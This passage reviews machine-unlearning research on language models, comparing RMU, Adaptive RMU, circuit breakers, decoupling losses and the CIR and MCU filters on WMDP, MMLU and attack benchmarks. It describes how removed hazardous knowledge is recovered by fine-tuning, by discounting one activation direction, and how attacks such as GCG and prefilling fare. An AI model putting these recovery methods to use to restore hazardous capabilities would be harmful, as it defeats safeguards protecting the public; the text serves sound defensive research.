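Adaptive RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's average accuracy on WMDP biology by a further 13.1% at layers 3 to 10 and 15.6% at layers 11 to 31, compared with RMU. For cybersecurity, the figures were 3.6% and 9.6%. At layer 7, where RMU already worked well, the difference was smaller:

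| Zephyr-7B, layer 7 | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7% | 43.5% | 58.1% |
| RMU, c = 6.5 | 28.8% | 28.8% | 56.8% |
| Adaptive RMU, β = 5 | 23.7% | 26.5% | 55.0% |

Adaptive RMU brought both WMDP scores to about chance and reduced the MMLU score by 1.8 points more than RMU did. The comparison across layers is somewhat unfair to RMU because it used the same coefficient at every layer. If activations at a layer have similar norms, Adaptive RMU's coefficient, β·‖h_old‖, is nearly constant there, and RMU might do just as well with a fixed c chosen for that layer.

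Dang and colleagues argue that Adaptive RMU requires less tuning, because a developer can search for one β instead of a separate c at every layer. They tried β = 2, 3, 5 and 10, and acknowledge that the problem is only partly solved because β still has to be searched for.

Results on three other models are less even. The table gives WMDP biology and MMLU accuracy after Adaptive RMU at selected layers.

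| Layer | Yi-6B: biology | MMLU | Llama-3-8B: biology | MMLU | Mistral-7B: biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8% | 60.0% | 71.2% | 62.0% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| 7 | 26.1% | 56.5% | 29.3% | 60.0% | 26.3% | 55.7% |
| 11 | 27.4% | 48.1% | 64.9% | 61.3% | 27.6% | 35.1% |
| 17 | 30.3% | 45.4% | 35.5% | 61.3% | 27.4% | 56.7% |
| 24 | 53.2% | 59.7% | 56.7% | 61.5% | 61.1% | 58.2% |
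| 31 | 64.8% | 60.1% | 70.4% | 62.1% | 66.0% | 58.2% |

Biology accuracy fell below 40% at 17 of the 29 layers tested in Yi-6B, 16 in Mistral-7B and 8 in Llama-3-8B. Neighbouring layers can also give very different results. In Yi-6B, biology accuracy was about 26% after unlearning at layer 7 or layer 9, but 63.3% at layer 8. Scaling the target to the activations therefore helps at many layers, but the choice of layer still matters.

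The weak results at the deepest layers probably have a cause unrelated to the target's length. A model answers a multiple-choice question from the activation of the prompt's last token, which in these tests came from the word "Answer:". Attention brings information about the hazardous words to that token, layer by layer. If unlearning disrupts the activations of the hazardous words at layer 7, later layers pass disrupted information to the last token. By layer 31, the last token's activation already contains nearly all the information used to answer, so disrupting the hazardous words there has little effect on the answer. Training may also barely change the last token's activation, because that token contains nothing hazardous.

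### The cost of a longer target

A longer target usually produces more forgetting but also more damage to general knowledge. Dang tested RMU with target lengths (coefficients) from 6.5 to 100 and found that larger ones lowered WMDP accuracy faster but also caused a significant drop in MMLU accuracy. The best length therefore depends on how much general knowledge a developer is willing to lose.

Adaptive RMU has the same problem when the unwanted subject is close to knowledge that should stay. Dang and colleagues used it to remove economics, law and physics from Zephyr-7B, with Wikitext as the retain set. At layer 7, accuracy fell from 58.0% to 27.0% on economics and from 55.6% to 26.4% on law, but it also fell from 58.9% to 39.4% on the remaining MMLU subjects. At layer 19, accuracy on the remaining subjects fell little, but economics and law both fell only to 54.4%.

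Replacing Wikitext with harmless texts from the same fields did not solve the problem. When Dang and colleagues used WMDP's own retain sets for biology and cybersecurity, Adaptive RMU left biology accuracy above 60% at 26 of the 29 layers. It brought biology accuracy close to chance only at layers 6 and 10, where MMLU accuracy fell to about 30%.

Dang takes this as evidence that RMU and Adaptive RMU cannot truly distinguish harmful knowledge from general knowledge. On average, 20.8% of the words in a biology retain text also appeared in a given forget text. All English texts share common words, so it is hard to say how unusual this overlap is without the same figure for Wikitext. Still, the results suggest that choosing a better length or layer cannot make up for a retain set that is too similar to the forget set.

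Longer targets also make an unlearned model more fragile on harmless questions that contain a word from the forget set. In the paper that introduced RSV, Dang and colleagues found that accuracy on such questions tended to fall as c or β increased. They suggest unlearning at an earlier layer, since deeper layers need longer targets.

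## Random targets and decoupling compared directly

A fair comparison of random targets and decoupling would change only the forget loss. Zou and colleagues came close in 2024 by trying other forget losses in their circuit-breaker training procedure. Later comparisons use the same model and data for both methods, but the methods usually differ in more than the loss, such as in which layers they train.

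### The circuit-breakers ablation

Zou and colleagues compared RR's cosine loss with RMU's loss and two variants, RandP and RandC, which use a new random unit vector at every step. RandP's vectors have only positive coordinates, while RandC's are centred on zero, so about half their coordinates are negative. The table gives the average success rate of six attacks on HarmBench, including prefilling and direct manipulation of the model's activations.

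| | Llama-3-8B: attacks | MT-Bench | Mistral-7B: attacks | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | did not converge | – | 2.8% | 7.1 |
| RandC | did not converge | – | – | – |
| RandP | 9.7% | 8.0 | 6.1% | below 7.5 |
| RR | 2.5% | 8.0 | 7.0% | 7.5 |

The paper's main results include five of the six attacks. These five succeeded on average 43% of the time against the original Llama-3-8B and 78% against the original Mistral-7B, so every loss that converged blocked most attacks.

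On Llama-3-8B, attacks succeeded about four times as often against RandP as against RR, though both had the same MT-Bench score. On Mistral-7B, RMU blocked more attacks than RR but lost 0.4 points more on MT-Bench. With only one result per loss, we can't tell whether stronger RR training would have reached the same trade-off.

The training data mattered nearly as much as the loss. When Zou and colleagues left out the examples designed to get past Llama-3-8B's refusals, the success rate of attacks on RR rose from 2.5% to 5.8%. When they left refusals out of the retain set, the rate fell to 0.6%, but the model became less capable.

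Zou and colleagues concluded that the cosine loss was more stable than the alternatives. But Sondej and Yang found it hard to tune when they used circuit breakers to remove facts. Small changes in the settings shifted the balance between forgetting and retaining, and in one run on cybersecurity facts the retain loss abruptly undid the earlier forgetting. The cosine loss may therefore be stable only compared with the random-vector losses in Zou and colleagues' setup.

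### Whether the failure was RMU's

RMU's failure to converge on Llama-3-8B was probably due more to the settings than to the method. RMU converged on Mistral-7B in the same ablation. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) also used it to reduce accuracy on WMDP biology from 70% to 26% in the same instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B that Zou and colleagues had used. Che and colleagues trained the full weights of layers 5 to 7 with a coefficient of 20, whereas circuit breakers use low-rank adapters and apply the loss at layers 10 and 20.

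The target's length is one likely cause. Zou and colleagues describe the target in this ablation as a "constant random unit vector". If its length was 1, it was probably much shorter than the activations at those layers. If they scaled it up, they may have used a single coefficient for both layer 10 and layer 20, although activations are usually longer at layer 20. A fixed length had already failed beyond layer 10 on Zephyr-7B.

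Another possible cause is the form of the loss. Zou and colleagues write the loss as a plain distance, whereas RMU squares the distance. The gradient of a squared distance grows with the distance, so an activation 100 units from its target has a gradient of size 200. With a plain distance, the gradient always has size 1. The forget loss may therefore have been too weak compared with the retain loss while the activation was still far from its target.

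RMU may also work over a narrower range of settings on Llama-3-8B than on other models. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) reports a search over RMU settings on this model. The resulting model scored 49.4% on WMDP biology and 37.0% on cybersecurity, with MMLU down to 40.1%, so it had lost much general knowledge while keeping some of the hazardous knowledge. Adaptive RMU also worked at only about half as many layers in Llama-3-8B as in Mistral-7B.

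RMU can therefore work on Llama-3-8B, but finding settings that work takes effort. This is better evidence for Zou and colleagues' complaint about tuning than for the idea that a random target is unsuitable in principle.

### Why positive random vectors worked

Zou and colleagues do not explain why RandP worked and RandC failed, but a short calculation that is not from their paper gives a likely reason. When the target changes at every step, a squared loss is smallest at the average of the targets. In two dimensions, the targets (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) average to (0.7, 0.7), which is nearly as long as either one. If (−0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6) are added as equally likely targets, the average of all four is (0, 0) and the pulls cancel.

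The same happens in thousands of dimensions. Suppose that each of the d coordinates is a random number between 0 and 1, as in RMU. A coordinate averages 1/2 and its square averages 1/3. Two such vectors therefore have a dot product of about d/4, and each has a squared norm of about d/3, so

cosine ≈ (d/4) / (d/3) = 3/4

If every vector is scaled to length 1, the average of many has length √(3/4), or about 0.87, and points along the diagonal, the direction in which all coordinates are equal. RandP therefore pulls activations in much the same direction at every step, and its average pull is 87% as strong as a fixed unit vector's.

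With vectors centred on zero, the average cosine is 0. Over the 150 steps that Zou and colleagues normally used, the average of the targets would have a length of about 1/√150, or 0.08, and it would get shorter with more steps. RandC therefore gives training almost no consistent direction.

This conclusion doesn't depend on squaring the distance. No coordinate is special, so the best direction for positive vectors is still the diagonal, and no direction is better than another for vectors spread evenly around zero.

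RandP thus behaves much like a method with a fixed target, even though it draws a new vector each time. Its success is evidence that pushing in a consistent direction works, but little evidence about whether changing targets do. Simko and colleagues also used a target that changes during training, the average of the new harmful activations. That average probably moves slowly, so it can still pull activations in a consistent direction.

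The calculation also shows that RMU's "random" direction is far from a uniform draw on the sphere. Every RMU target of length c has a component of about 0.87c along the diagonal and about 0.5c in a direction that varies between draws. Two RMU targets are typically about 41 degrees apart, compared with nearly 90 degrees for two uniform draws in 4,096 dimensions. The coordinates of an RMU target are all positive, which would happen in a uniform draw with probability 1 in 2⁴⁰⁹⁶.

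Repeating RMU with different random seeds therefore covers only a small part of the possible directions. The shared component can also have different effects in different models. GPT-2 subtracts the average coordinate from its activations before each attention and MLP computation, which removes this diagonal component. Llama and Mistral models rescale their activations without subtracting the average, so the component reaches their later layers.

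### Resampling an additive target

Dang and colleagues used an additive target in their resampling experiment, in which Zephyr-7B forgot only when the random vector stayed fixed. The cosine in the table is between the new and original activations on WMDP.

| | WMDP | MMLU | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4% | 58.4% | – |
| One fixed random vector | 26.5% | 56.4% | 0.11 |
| New random vector at each step | 53.1% | 58.2% | 0.98 |

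Their explanation is that successive vectors are nearly orthogonal, so the updates conflict and undo one another. The additive target allows a more exact account. If u is a unit vector that averages to zero over many draws, the expected forget loss is

E‖h_new − (h_old + c·u)‖² = ‖h_new − h_old‖² + c²

Training cannot change the second term. The first term is smallest when the activation doesn't change, so the forget loss acts as a second retain loss on the hazardous text. This predicts a cosine of 0.98.

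With RMU's positive vectors, the average target would instead lie 0.87c from the original activation along the diagonal, and the model should still forget. Dang and colleagues' theory assumes uniform draws on the sphere, and the outcome of their experiment suggests that it also used vectors centred on zero. Repeating the experiment with positive vectors would be a simple test of this explanation.

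### Comparisons on hazardous knowledge

Che and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on WMDP. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the same 1,600 biology texts and up to 1,600 texts from Wikitext, and saved eight checkpoints of each run. The table shows each method's best checkpoint. AGIEval is a benchmark of questions from standardised exams, and ELM is an unlearning method that trains a model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge being removed.

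| | WMDP biology | MMLU | AGIEval | MT-Bench | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 64% | 41% | 7.8 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 26% | 59% | 42% | 6.8 | 0.84 |
| Representation Noising | 29% | 59% | 37% | 7.1 | 0.78 |
| RR | 26% | 61% | 44% | 7.6 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24% | 59% | 37% | 7.6 | 0.95 |

The unlearning score is the drop in WMDP accuracy minus the loss of general ability, divided by the drop that would bring WMDP to chance. For RMU, this is (0.44 − 0.06) / 0.45, or 0.84. MT-Bench makes up half of the measure of general ability and accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between RMU and RR.

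RR removed as much knowledge as RMU and preserved more general ability, although Zou and colleagues had designed it to prevent harmful answers, not to remove hazardous knowledge. The random target may not be the reason for RMU's lower score, because Che and colleagues followed each method's original implementation and so trained low-rank adapters for RR but full weights for RMU. Zou and colleagues had chosen adapters because they found them more stable and better at preserving the model's knowledge. But adapters don't guarantee a good score, since gradient difference, which raises the loss on hazardous text while keeping it low on ordinary text, also used them and scored 0.17.

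*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares RMU with Sondej and Yang's dot-product loss, another form of decoupling, by training Llama-3.1-8B with each method on the same cybersecurity data.

They also tested each loss with Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), a filter that Sondej and Yang developed. The update to a weight matrix depends on the activations entering it and the gradients at its output. CIR removes the components of both that many texts share, so the update mostly affects what is specific to the hazardous facts. Without such a filter, when Sondej and Yang made a small model forget that Paris is the capital of France, it also forgot that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly.

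| | WMDP cyber | MMLU | Rise in loss on WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 65.1% | – |
| RMU | 28.7% | 52.8% | 20.7% |
| Dot-product loss | 27.3% | 61.8% | 13.2% |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0% | 64.1% | 0.6% |
| Dot-product loss with CIR | 20.2% | 65.0% | 0.1% |

Without CIR, the two losses produced similar forgetting, but MMLU was nine points lower with RMU. With CIR, the MMLU gap was less than one point. Much of RMU's damage to general knowledge therefore seems to come from changing components that hazardous and ordinary text share, and a filter can prevent most of this damage without changing the target. CIR also reduced the damage in biology, where RMU lowered MMLU to 45.5% without CIR but only to 63.7% with it, while WMDP accuracy was within about three points of chance in both cases.

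The two methods also act on different parts of the model: the dot-product loss on the MLP outputs, and RMU on the residual stream. Sondej and Yang report that moving their own loss from the residual stream to the MLP outputs improved the trade-off between forgetting and damage by 40%, so some of the dot-product loss's advantage may come from where it acts.

These results seem to conflict with Sondej and Yang's finding that circuit breakers barely reduced WMDP accuracy. The results differ mostly because Sondej and Yang allowed less damage. Even when they relaxed their limit for the older methods, they stopped training once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 3%. They did not test RMU, but it raised that loss by 20.7% in Xiao and colleagues' cybersecurity run, so it would probably have reached even the relaxed limit early.

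### A random direction without a set length

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, kept RMU's random direction but removed the set length. Their forget loss is half of the length-independent loss described earlier, so it needs no coefficient:

L_forget = 1 − cos(h_new, u)

They expected direction to matter more than exact position for both forgetting and retaining, so they also used a cosine in the retain loss.

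The overall score is a forgetting score multiplied by a general ability score, both corrected for guessing. If MMLU accuracy is 62.5%, the ability score is (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5, so even perfect forgetting gives 0.5 overall. An unchanged model scores above zero because it keeps its general ability and already gets some of the forgetting-test questions wrong.

| WMDP | Original model | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Cosine to a random vector |
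|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

A score of 0.00 means general knowledge fell to chance. This happened with the cosine loss on Llama-3.1-8B and with Adaptive RMU on Mistral-7B. The cosine retain loss may have contributed to the collapse on Llama, since it lets activations on ordinary text grow or shrink freely.

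The cosine loss did best on the other three models, but the comparison probably favours it. Atil and colleagues used reinforcement learning to adjust its retain weight during training but kept the weight fixed for both versions of RMU. RMU also showed no net gain on Llama-3.1-8B, although Xiao and colleagues used it to bring that model's cybersecurity accuracy close to chance. Better settings for RMU might therefore have closed much of the gap.

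The Mistral-7B result is the most useful for the debate over length. The model's original MMLU accuracy is about 60%, so perfect forgetting with no loss of ability would score about 0.46. The cosine loss reached 0.43, so a random direction was enough without a set length. Length could still be the cause, because training with a cosine loss tends to lengthen activations anyway.

### Comparisons on harmful behaviour

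RMU did well against attacks on Mistral-7B and RR did well on WMDP, although each method was designed for a different task. Yousefpour and colleagues tested RMU, circuit breakers (RR) and their own method, RepBend, on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with eight attacks. They report that RepBend gave a better trade-off between safety and general ability than both. RepBend has no preset target, so this result is further evidence that blocking harmful answers does not require a random target.

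Random targets did poorly against toxic language. Atil and colleagues used prompts that tend to elicit abusive text, scored the continuations with a toxicity classifier and combined the result with the MMLU score as before. RMU's combined score was the same as the original model's on Qwen2.5-7B and slightly lower on the other three models. A version of Atil and colleagues' own cosine loss reduced toxicity by only 2–3%.

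They then replaced the random direction with directions that had a meaning. At each of nine layers, they trained a probe to recognise toxic text, and the forget loss penalised the activation's component along the probe's direction wᵢ:

L_forget = sum over layers i of (hᵢ · wᵢ)²

This reduced toxicity by 6–24%. Atil and colleagues argue that hazardous knowledge and toxicity need different losses because a model represents them differently. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between the toxicity directions of two different layers was usually below 0.5, so a single direction could not represent toxicity throughout the model.

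The number of layers may explain the improvement just as well as the choice of direction. When Atil and colleagues applied the probe-based loss to only one or two layers of Llama-3.1-8B, toxicity stayed close to its original level. Larger reductions required three or more layers. RMU applies its loss at a single layer, so it might have failed here even with a meaningful target.

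## Whether the knowledge is removed or covered up

An unlearned model can score near chance on WMDP either because its weights no longer contain the facts or because the facts remain but the disrupted activations prevent later layers from using them. Xiao and colleagues define ideal unlearning using mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Under their definition, the weights should reveal almost nothing about the forget set. Mutual information is hard to calculate for a large model, so researchers instead test whether the knowledge comes back under various conditions.

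### The early case for removal

Li and colleagues argued in 2024 that RMU does more than hide knowledge. Their main evidence came from linear probes, simple classifiers that take the activations at one layer as input. They trained each probe to pick the correct option on half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions and tested it on the other half. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than chance.

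However, a probe reads activations, not weights. In Zephyr-7B, RMU trains only layers 5 to 7 of 32, so the other 29 layers keep whatever facts their weights held before. If the activations leaving layer 7 no longer let those layers retrieve the facts, a probe won't detect them. The probes may also have missed a faint signal, because each biology probe had 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 weights to fit from about 640 training questions. Li and colleagues wrote that, because they had changed only three layers, "RMU perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

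Their other evidence was the gibberish that the unlearned Yi-34B produced under the GCG attack, even after more than seven hours of computation. Dang and colleagues explain this result through the attack's search for better prompts. The search estimates how a change in each token would affect the attacker's loss, and this estimate is a product of two slopes:

(change in loss per change in activation) × (change in activation per change in token)

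They assume, as in their argument about wrong answers, that the activation on any hazardous text is c·u plus a small error. Since c·u doesn't depend on the prompt, the second slope is close to zero. The product is therefore also close to zero and can't usefully guide the search.

But a small error does not guarantee a small slope. The function 0.01·sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. The argument also requires an absolute target. An additive target, h_old + c·u, responds to each token exactly as the original activation did, yet additive targets also bring WMDP accuracy close to chance. Dang and colleagues support the argument with Li and colleagues' experiment, which covered only two prompts. Even if the argument is right, it explains only why one kind of search fails, and the weights could still hold all the knowledge.

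### What fine-tuning brings back

However, Li and colleagues found that Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr-7B derives, recovered its WMDP cybersecurity accuracy when they fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget set after unlearning. They used CUT, the first release of their method, rather than RMU.

They replied that this was outside their threat model, which covers hosted models that a company applies unlearning to just before serving them. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether the knowledge was gone.

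Their experiment cannot settle that either, because the model may have learned the relevant facts again from the forget set. A more informative test is to fine-tune the model on some facts and measure its accuracy on others from the same field. Deeb and Roger introduced this test in 2024, and Xiao and colleagues cite recovery rates above 88% from that work.

Fine-tuning can restore accuracy even when the data comes from an unrelated field. In a later experiment, further training on school mathematics problems raised the WMDP biology accuracy of an RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 28% to 70% and lowered its MMLU accuracy by three points. The original model scored 73% on WMDP biology. The mathematics problems did not teach virology, so most of the recovered accuracy almost certainly came from knowledge that RMU had left in the weights.

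### One dominant direction

In 2024, Arditi and Chughtai compared the activations of Zephyr-7B with those of its published RMU version to look for what might be covering up the knowledge. On hazardous prompts, the activations diverged sharply at the output of layer 7, where RMU applies its loss, and the activation norm jumped there too. Much of the difference lay along a single direction for each subject. RMU seemed to have taught the model to add one large vector to its activations whenever a prompt was hazardous.

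They then discounted that component and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned:

share returned = (accuracy without the component − accuracy after RMU) / (original accuracy − accuracy after RMU)

The share was about 71% for biology and 45% for cybersecurity. Based on the scores Li and colleagues published for Zephyr-7B, this is a rise from 31% to about 54% in biology and from 28% to about 35% in cybersecurity. The model also wrote coherently again, but not always correctly. When asked about drug resistance in influenza, it fluently denied a fact the original model had stated.

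Arditi and Chughtai concluded that RMU has a shallow effect, in which the added vector hides knowledge that is otherwise still usable, and a deeper one, the loss of knowledge that remains without the vector. To explain the deeper effect, they suggest that RMU repurposes some of the MLP's neurons, the units that respond to particular patterns in the activations. Neurons that used to contribute facts in hazardous contexts would now write the added vector instead, so removing the vector would not bring those facts back. Their first experiments on this idea were inconclusive.

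The remaining loss is probably an upper estimate of the deeper part, because the disruption may spread over several directions and discounting only one would leave the rest in place.

The size of the shallow part also shows how far training was from reaching RMU's target. If every activation had reached c·u, removing their component along u would leave nothing. If training had instead added a vector along u to each activation, almost all of the original activation would remain, because so little of it lies along a random direction. The return of 71% of the lost biology accuracy therefore suggests that training toward RMU's absolute target had largely the same effect as adding such a vector.

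### Replications on other models

*Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them* (duahaulaplanh, 2026), written for an undergraduate thesis, repeated the analysis on Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. Removing one direction shared by both subjects restored 74.2% of the lost accuracy in biology and 65.8% in cybersecurity. Removing a random direction at right angles to it restored almost none, so the effect was specific to the direction RMU had introduced.

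The biology and cybersecurity directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 at many layers, which the thesis interprets as a sign that the model had learned one mechanism for both subjects. A simpler explanation is that any two RMU targets already have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The result is even less surprising if the training used the same target for both subjects.

duahaulaplanh used a sparse autoencoder to find which interpretable features contribute to the direction. In the original model, the features that contributed most concerned general subjects such as programming and statistics. In the RMU model, they concerned infectious diseases and medical imaging. This makes sense because a model must still recognize hazardous text to add a disruptive vector only there, so RMU depends on some of the subject knowledge it is supposed to remove.

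The thesis also proposes a remedy, which searches for a direction r that disrupts the model's output and penalises activations along it:

L_forget = average of ‖h_new − c·u‖² + λ(h_new · r)²

If r turned out to be RMU's own direction u, this would only shorten the target. The sum is smallest when the component along u is c/(1 + λ), so λ = 1 would halve the target's length and leave the single-direction mechanism in place. The remedy can force a different solution only if r differs from u.

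In a similar analysis of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the RMU model's biology accuracy rose from 28.0% to 53.9%, recovering 57% of the loss. Not all of the regained accuracy reflected usable knowledge. In a small sample of questions whose answers had changed, the model's written reasoning supported the correct option in only 40% of cases. In another 37%, it contradicted the chosen option or made no sense. The RMU model gave similarly muddled explanations for 37% of the questions it had answered correctly all along, compared with about 7% for the original model, so RMU itself caused much of the muddle.

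The same work tested whether the models were only refusing to answer. Only one model, made with a variant of RMU, allowed a clean test. Removing its refusal direction stopped the refusals but restored none of its biology accuracy. Something other than refusal was covering up the knowledge, at least in that model.

### Why relearning may be easy

The single-direction analysis does not explain why fine-tuning on one set of facts restores others. Sondej and Yang attribute this to damage to patterns that many facts share. A model can become less likely to name Paris as the capital of France because it has lost that fact or because it has lost the meaning of "capital". Fine-tuning on other capitals repairs the second kind of damage, which also restores the answer "Paris".

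They tested this in 50 unlearning runs, following each with the same fine-tuning. In each run, they noted the WMDP accuracy when the loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to about that level at most, so it reversed only the forgetting that had come after that point. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest value at which the pattern held, which somewhat weakens the evidence. But the pattern would help explain RMU's fragility. In Xiao and colleagues' cybersecurity run, RMU raised the loss far beyond the threshold, so most of its forgetting there probably came after that point.

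Xiao and colleagues give a more geometric account based on principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation and tend to represent what many texts share, while the many minor components represent details of particular texts.

For each component, they measured how much of the change made by unlearning fine-tuning later reversed:

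recovery = (h_unlearned − h_relearned) / (h_unlearned − h_original)

If unlearning moves a coordinate along a component from 10 to 2 and relearning brings it back to 9, the recovery is (2 − 9)/(2 − 10), or 88%. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. It reversed much less of the change in the minor components. Xiao and colleagues found this pattern with gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and the dot-product loss.

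They also derive it mathematically. If a component has variance σ², its recovery after T steps is approximately

1 − exp(−r·σ²·T)

where r is a constant rate. Suppose that r·T = 0.03. A component with variance 100 then recovers by 95%, and one with variance 1 recovers by 3%. Fine-tuning texts from the same field all push the dominant components in similar directions, so the updates add up. Their effects on minor components differ from text to text and mostly cancel.

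The measurements support the account better than the derivation does. The derivation treats the network as approximately linear, and it fits RMU less well than the other methods because it assumes that the target adds only a little noise to the training signal. RMU's target is the same for every text and contributes a term of size c² along u, which is 90,000 at c = 300.

### Collapse of Irrelevant Representations

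If damage to shared patterns makes unlearning reversible, a method should leave those patterns alone. Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), the filter that reduced RMU's damage to general knowledge, does this before training calculates each update to a weight matrix, which is the product of an activation and a gradient. From each of these two vectors, CIR removes the direction of its average over many texts, then the leading principal components p₁ to p_k:

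a_pure = a′ − Σ (a′ · pᵢ)pᵢ

where a′ is the activation without its average direction. Sondej and Yang remove 24 components from activations and 36 from gradients, and recalculate the components after each pass through the forget set.

Suppose the activation is (5, 2, 1), with the first two coordinates common to many texts, and the gradient is (4, 1), with the first coordinate common. The ordinary update has six entries, the largest being 4 × 5 = 20. The filter sets the common coordinates to zero, which leaves (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1), so the update's only nonzero entry is 1. Training then needs more steps, but it changes only the weights that connect coordinates specific to these facts.

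The filter can be used with different forget losses. In one search on cybersecurity facts, Sondej and Yang trained layers 6 to 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and measured accuracy after relearning. With the circuit-breakers cosine loss alone, accuracy was 57.2%, about the same as for the original model. Adding the CIR filter lowered it to 43.7%, and then replacing the cosine loss with their dot-product loss lowered it to 37.4%. The filter lowered accuracy about twice as much as the change of loss did.

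Sondej and Yang's main comparison allows circuit breakers 30 times as much damage to general performance as CIR. Even so, CIR lowered accuracy after relearning by 80 times as much as circuit breakers in biology and 30 times as much in cybersecurity. Their NeurIPS abstract gives these ratios as 30 and 6. CIR has a clear advantage in both versions, but its exact size is uncertain because circuit breakers barely lowered accuracy in this test, which makes the ratios unstable. If CIR lowered accuracy by 24 points, a ratio of 80 would mean that circuit breakers lowered it by 0.3 points, and a ratio of 30 would mean 0.8 points.

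The forget set also made the task easier than removing a whole field would be. It had three short sentences for each of 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions, which Sondej and Yang had filtered and split into development and test sets. They found that longer texts with harmless filler caused more damage. Existing collections on hazardous subjects are mostly harmless text, so protecting a real model would require experts to write far more material, which would be dangerous to publish.

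Some of the remaining recovery may also be guesswork. The correct option was the longest one in 52% of the 21 cybersecurity questions on which relearning raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the other seven. A model could regain some of the lost accuracy by learning to prefer longer, more detailed answers.

### Minor Component Unlearning

Xiao and colleagues' own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which they introduced in May 2026, changes the loss instead of the update. It removes the average direction and the leading principal components from each activation before calculating the forget loss. For RMU, the loss becomes

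L_forget = ‖P(h_new) − c·u‖²

where P(h_new) is what remains of the activation. Suppose the first coordinate of the activation (10, 2) is dominant. The loss then depends only on the 2, and training has no direct reason to change the 10. For the dot-product loss, MCU applies the same operation to both the new and the original MLP outputs.

The table shows WMDP accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B right after unlearning and again after fine-tuning on other facts from the same field. Accuracy here is the average probability that the model assigns to the correct option.

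| | Cyber: unlearned | Cyber: relearned | Biology: unlearned | Biology: relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 64.0% | – |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 27.9% | 47.6% |
| RMU with both | 31.7% | 43.3% | 32.2% | 39.5% |
| Dot-product loss | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| Dot-product loss with MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
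| Dot-product loss with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| Dot-product loss with both | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

Without either addition, decoupling was no more durable than a random target. Relearning restored 90% of the lost cybersecurity accuracy for RMU and 94% for the dot-product loss. In biology, it restored 62% and 85%, respectively. MCU alone barely helped RMU, lowering accuracy after relearning by about one point in each subject.

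CIR helped the dot-product loss much more than it helped RMU, probably because RMU uses the same target for every hazardous text. The gradient of RMU's loss is 2(h_new − c·u), where the c·u term is the same for all of these texts. CIR removes what gradients have in common, so it filters out most of the pull towards the random target. The remaining gradient mainly pulls the activations on different texts towards one another. The dot-product loss has no common target, and its gradient points along each text's own original output, so CIR leaves more of the useful signal intact. If this explanation is right, CIR makes unlearning more durable but works less well with a fixed target.

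Two control experiments support Xiao and colleagues' emphasis on dominant components. When they removed 32 random directions instead of the 32 dominant ones, cybersecurity accuracy after relearning was 37.6%, about the same as without MCU. To rule out a difference in starting points, they also compared versions of the model that had initially forgotten nearly the same amount. Relearning raised these versions' accuracy to 38.9% with CIR alone and to 32.6% with CIR and MCU.

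MCU's advantage over other additions is less consistent. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains the model toward weights at which small changes have little effect on the loss. Combined with the dot-product loss and CIR, SAM left cybersecurity accuracy at 28.5% after relearning, lower than the 31.6% with MCU. In biology, MCU did better, with 26.4% against SAM's 31.4%. The test was small, using a fifth of the facts, or about 41 in cybersecurity and 29 in biology, so each biology question counts for more than three percentage points.

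The combination also reduced recovery on two other models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. On Qwen3-8B, relearning raised cybersecurity accuracy by 7.4 points with MCU and by 13.7 points with only the dot-product loss and CIR.

A harder test was to train the unlearned Llama model to reproduce the original model's activations. Cybersecurity accuracy rose from 19.1% to 35.8% with the dot-product loss and CIR, but only from 25.8% to 28.7% when MCU was added. An attacker who had the original model would not need to do this, but the result suggests that the knowledge was harder to restore after adding MCU, even with the original activations as a guide.

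### Comparison with filtered training data

The obvious alternative to unlearning is to filter hazardous texts out of the original training data, but none of these experiments tests it. Li and colleagues discuss filtering but don't test a filtered model, and neither Sondej and Yang nor Xiao and colleagues use one as a baseline.

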